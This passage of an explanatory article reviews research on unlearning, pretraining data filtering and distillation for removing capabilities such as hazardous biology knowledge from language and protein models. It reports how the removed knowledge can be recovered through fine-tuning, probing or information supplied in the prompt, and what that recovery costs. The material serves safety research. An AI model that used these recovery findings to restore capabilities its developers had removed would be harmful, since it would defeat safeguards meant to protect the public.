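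Kaur's comparison of skilled testers with fixed lists of prompts lacks a hit rate, the share of placed abilities that a team finds. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has some ability, then searches for it and finds nothing. If the team never raises a false alarm, that chance falls to about 4 per cent with a hit rate of 90 per cent, but only to about 18 per cent with a hit rate of 50 per cent. Measuring the hit rate well takes many models. A team would have to find all of 59 placed abilities before it could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 5 per cent.

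Artificially hidden abilities may be easier or harder to find than those a model learns from ordinary text. Filtering experiments could provide a fairer test, because they produce pairs of models in which only one learned a subject during pretraining. Researchers could take one model trained on medical text and one that wasn't, train both to decline health questions, and ask evaluators to identify the one with medical knowledge.

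## Whether an absent capability stays absent

Even if those evaluators correctly identified the model that had never learned medicine, their finding would apply only to the weights they tested. If the retailer then published the weights, anyone could fine-tune them on medical text, so the finding would be useful only to the extent that teaching the model medicine is difficult.

The developer of an open-weight model can therefore claim only that restoring the ability takes at least a stated amount of data, computing and skill. Even that difficulty matters only if the attacker can't get the ability more easily elsewhere. If an equally capable model with its medical knowledge intact is free to download, it doesn't matter whether restoring the retailer's model costs fifty dollars or a million.

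### Removing a capability after training

Unlearning is most useful to a developer who is short of time or money, because it needs no new pretraining run and works on existing models, including those someone else trained. It can also address a risk discovered late. If the retailer's lawyers first raised medicine as a risk a week before launch, it would be too late to filter the training text or train a removable module.

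*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed unlearning mainly for models that users reach through a developer's interface. If someone got past such a model's refusals, the dangerous knowledge would already have been removed. The developer could still give approved researchers the original version.

Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes a model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes for a token and passes to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces large, meaningless activations at a chosen layer, which later layers struggle to use. On ordinary text, it keeps the activations close to what they were. The method minimises

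> L = L<sub>forget</sub> + α · L<sub>retain</sub>
>
> L<sub>forget</sub> = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t of hazardous text
>
> L<sub>retain</sub> = average of ‖M(t) − M<sub>0</sub>(t)‖² over tokens t of ordinary text

where M(t) is the list of activations in the model being changed, M<sub>0</sub>(t) is the same list in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else. In the retailer's assistant, "ibuprofen" would produce noise and "bookcase" would produce the same activations as before.

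Li and colleagues measured success with WMDP, the weapons-related question set that Anthropic later used to test its filter. Its 4,157 questions, written by experts, cover knowledge that is close to hazardous but not itself sensitive. RMU used related papers and code for training, never the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25.

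| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

They also trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from the models' internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. They took this as evidence that RMU had done more than hide the knowledge. But RMU also impaired some knowledge close to what it targeted. Scores on college biology held up, while scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply.

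### Knowledge that was still in the weights

Within months, two studies showed that most of the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method has really removed that fact, the weights should give no clue whether the true year was 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

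> I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and asked about the others. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so good answers about the others had to come from knowledge that unlearning had not removed.

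Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on facts from pretraining. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining. This ratio counts lucky guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge was recovered. If the original model scored 65 per cent on four-option questions and the unlearned one scored 57, the ratio would be 88 per cent, but the share of real knowledge recovered would be nearer 80. Retraining recovered the years even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that it wrecked the model's general ability.

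Unlearning worked better on facts that the model had learned only recently. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then tried to remove them, the ratio stayed below 35 per cent with two of the three methods. Tests that use freshly taught facts can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is. A method could also pass Deeb and Roger's own test by hiding each fact separately rather than removing it, and the test doesn't apply to a skill such as programming, which doesn't divide into unrelated facts.

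*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined a published RMU model that scored 29.9 per cent on the WMDP biology questions. The most effective recovery method raised its score to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 for the original model, and barely changed its general knowledge. Some recovery methods left the weights untouched, so the weights must still have contained the knowledge. With the same small effort applied to each model, the RMU model recovered to 61.6 per cent, a model treated with a second unlearning method reached 52.7, and a model trained to refuse such questions reached 57.0. With more effort, all three recovered fully. At the smaller effort, RMU was therefore easier to undo than ordinary refusal training, even though the earlier classifier had detected almost nothing in models treated with RMU.

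*K-Bench* (2026) observes that methods which edit a model's weights are still evaluated as if the model's answers to a set of test questions were enough to show what it knows. Methods that intervene only while the model is running may suppress an answer while leaving the knowledge intact. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in its post on *Deep Ignorance* that this kind of suppression is plausible only when users reach a model through an interface the developer monitors. That was also the main use Li and colleagues had in mind.

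### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why good behaviour after unlearning is poor evidence that a capability is gone. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the subject to forget, and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical on both Korean and English text. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

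They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model. It ended up with the same outputs but relearned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any Korean. The same thing happened in arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction and forget multiplication and division. Two models can therefore give practically the same answers but need very different amounts of training to recover a capability. An evaluator who only asks questions can't tell which model would recover it faster.

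This suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning and then distilled the result into a fresh model, which means they trained the fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's output probabilities. The fresh model learned from outputs that no longer displayed the forgotten subject, so it picked up little of that subject. It also relearned the subject much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model whose training text had never included it.

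Distilling into a completely fresh model costs about as much as training one, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and then repairing it by distillation:

> θ<sub>damaged</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>unlearned</sub> + αβN

Here N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which discards its weights. Raising α made the removal more durable but increased the computing needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered text and took 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training text, which may be the more valuable saving, since labelling trillions of tokens is one of the main obstacles to filtering. But the method still uses most of a training run's computing, which is too much for a last-minute fix.

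The results were less clear on a more realistic task. With Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, distillation made the removal of WMDP knowledge more durable, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original training corpus. They expect a developer with more resources to do better, but this has not yet been shown.

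### Deep Ignorance: biology text left out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

Filtering prevents most hidden knowledge from forming. The largest open test of how long this lasts is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering.

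Their filter had two stages. They used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers related to biological threats, and kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90 per cent of the corpus. They then used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to delete. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. A stronger version skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main corpus. Their "weak" version used the classifier only in the last stage of pretraining, which contained more scientific text.

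A model can do well on the WMDP biology questions without any knowledge of biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Chance is 25 per cent on both tests.

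| Training text | Multiple choice | Options not shown | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering barely changed general ability. The filtered models did no better or hardly better than chance on the harder test, but on the multiple-choice test they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage may come from skill at eliminating wrong options, but the result does not show that the models knew nothing relevant.

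To test whether fine-tuning could restore the filtered knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the removed subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might when adapting a model, didn't bring back any of the knowledge.

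In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper. They describe 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning as not very much in absolute terms, and note that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more, since most of the skill is needed for the first hundred. They also tested only one size of model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, and a stronger attack than theirs might have succeeded sooner.

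They also tried adding false information to the training text, hoping that the capability would be even harder to restore in a misinformed model than in an ignorant one. The false documents gave no convincing benefit beyond filtering and often raised scores on the biology tests, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

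Circuit-breaking, another method applied after training, fine-tunes small additions to the network so that harmful text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before. By itself, it suppressed biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, but even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid the suppression. Adding it to filtering made the models much less able to use the abstracts, and more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to direct interference with their internal activity. It added little or nothing to their resistance to fine-tuning, and no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

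O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right passage may not need a model to extract the answer from it. This is a fair point about their own test, in which a single abstract contained the answer. It would be less reassuring if the model could combine the results of fifty papers.

The developer of a closed model could benefit from this weakness by training one filtered model and attaching a library of sensitive papers only when a vetted user is asking. This would be another way to offer two levels of access from one training run.

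### Viral proteins left out of protein models

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), by Aaron Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and several universities, measures how much it takes to undo the effect of filtering a model's training data. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words, by predicting amino acids that have been hidden. Biologists use such models to judge how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights.

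Maiwald and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the widely used ESM-2 design. The broadest of their several data filters removed every viral protein and its close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They tested how well the models predicted hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

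The filter barely affected skill with non-viral proteins, changing the loss on them by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. Each model also ranked mutations, and its ranking was compared with laboratory results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between the smallest and largest models, agreement on non-viral proteins rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. On viral proteins, it rose by 0.196 without the filter but only 0.071 with it.

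The losses were uneven across virus families. Among the families with enough test sequences to measure, retroviruses accounted for about 77 per cent of the largest model's lost ability to predict hidden amino acids. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had got worse. Two other families showed almost no loss on that test. The unfiltered model had been best at retroviruses, so it had more ability to lose there. An average over all viruses would have hidden this unevenness.

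Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the removed proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows how much computing this took for the group of proteins on which models with 650 million parameters recovered most slowly. One exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations, and the dollar figures use the study's assumed computing prices for every model size.

| Parameters | Computing to recover | Approximate cost |
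|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Recovery was not perfect on every test, and it made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins. But about 80 dollars reversed the filter almost completely in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering weakens a chosen ability moderately well, but that someone with modest computing and the right data can undo it. They tested how well the models predict proteins, which is not a direct measure of the ability to do harm.

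### Two prices under 100 dollars

The same study re-examined *Deep Ignorance* and estimated that one of its full fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars, and certainly less than 100. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to recover the capability, while O'Brien and colleagues had presented their models as resisting up to that point. On either reading, fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training, about 10 hours on a high-end chip compared with more than 15,000.

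Neither price includes the cost of the data. For proteins, this makes little difference, because most of the sequences are in public databases. The same would be true of medicine, since anyone can buy a textbook, so the retailer's filter would delay a determined customer by about an afternoon.

Data for a real weapon may be much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training text could become the main obstacle, requiring tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time. They base this on WMDP, whose questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce even though they are fairly harmless. That figure is only a rough guide, because much of the money went into writing questions that an attacker wouldn't need. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how text quality affects the success of the fine-tuning.

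The protein study provides some evidence that data matters. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models became worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. The models evidently needed examples from a family to become good at it, and training on other viruses couldn't replace them. If a government or database could restrict the sequences from a few dangerous families, the filter would be harder to undo.

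Other results suggest that a capability removed by filtering can partly return. Training the largest filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model on one set of viral mutation tests and 33 per cent on another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the missing data still mattered, but less than the first result suggests. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) raises the same concern about open-weight genome models such as Evo 2. Scale AI, which collaborated on the research, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of a filtered model, where common techniques can recover it.

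### Whether the price rises with model size

Recovering a capability in a 3-billion-parameter model for 80 dollars would matter less if doing the same in a frontier model cost 80 million. Rathi and Radford found that filtering weakens larger models more, relative to unfiltered ones, and the protein study shows the same pattern. But these results describe models before anyone tampers with them, and the findings on recovery conflict.

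Larger protein models needed more computing and more data to recover the missing capability, both in absolute terms and as a share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues had expected the opposite, because larger models learn more from each example. The larger models did learn faster, but they also had a larger gap to close, which outweighed their faster learning. The researchers note that this contradicts Rathi and Radford, whose results showed no such rise in the share of pretraining.

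Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery at four model sizes by counting how many tokens of medical articles each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. They compared document filtering alone with filtering plus added steps to suppress medical knowledge.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
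| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

After filtering alone, the number of tokens needed to recover the capability fell slightly as the models grew. Whether recovery took less training in larger models depends on the unit. Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more pretraining text, so the recovery tokens fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining. But each token takes more computing in a larger model, so the total computing rose about sevenfold. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, so the share changed only with the number of recovery tokens. Using the same unit for both studies would remove only part of the disagreement, because the number of recovery tokens stayed nearly flat for medicine and rose for proteins.

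Suppression changed the trend much more than filtering did. At the largest size, it multiplied the tokens needed by about 20, while a model treated with RMU needed only about one and a half times as many as a filtered one at every size. Even so, 2.09 million tokens for a model of that size would cost only about four cents at the computing prices in the protein study. On medical questions, suppression had also lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of a longer fine-tuning run. Roland and colleagues' results for GRAM, in which larger models recovered less, are also inconclusive because their simulated attacker had the same amount of text at every model size.

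All of these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. Whether an absent capability would stay absent at frontier size depends on how steeply the cost of restoring it rises with model size. Undoing the protein filter in a 300-billion-parameter model would cost up to $8,000 if the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, and up to $790,000 if it rose with the square of that number. The protein results don't show which is right. The cost rose roughly in proportion to size from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, but much faster from 150 million to 650 million, and there was only one training run at each size.

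In a decisive experiment, researchers would train pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, at several sizes up to at least tens of billions of parameters. They would repeat the runs and use a harmless subject as the filter's target. They would judge recovery by what the models can do, since loss can return to normal before the ability does, and report separately the tokens, computing and money that recovery took. To test whether access to data is the real barrier, they would give three teams different material. One would have the exact text the filter removed, another only what it could gather from public sources on a fixed budget, and the third only text the filter had allowed. If the second team needed only slightly more resources than the first to recover the ability, restricting the data would add little protection.

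The retailer could supply two useful subjects for such a test, medicine and the assembly of furniture that it has designed but not yet sold. The second team should do well on medicine, because every library has books on it. The assembly instructions exist only on the company's computers, so for that subject the data might account for nearly the whole price.
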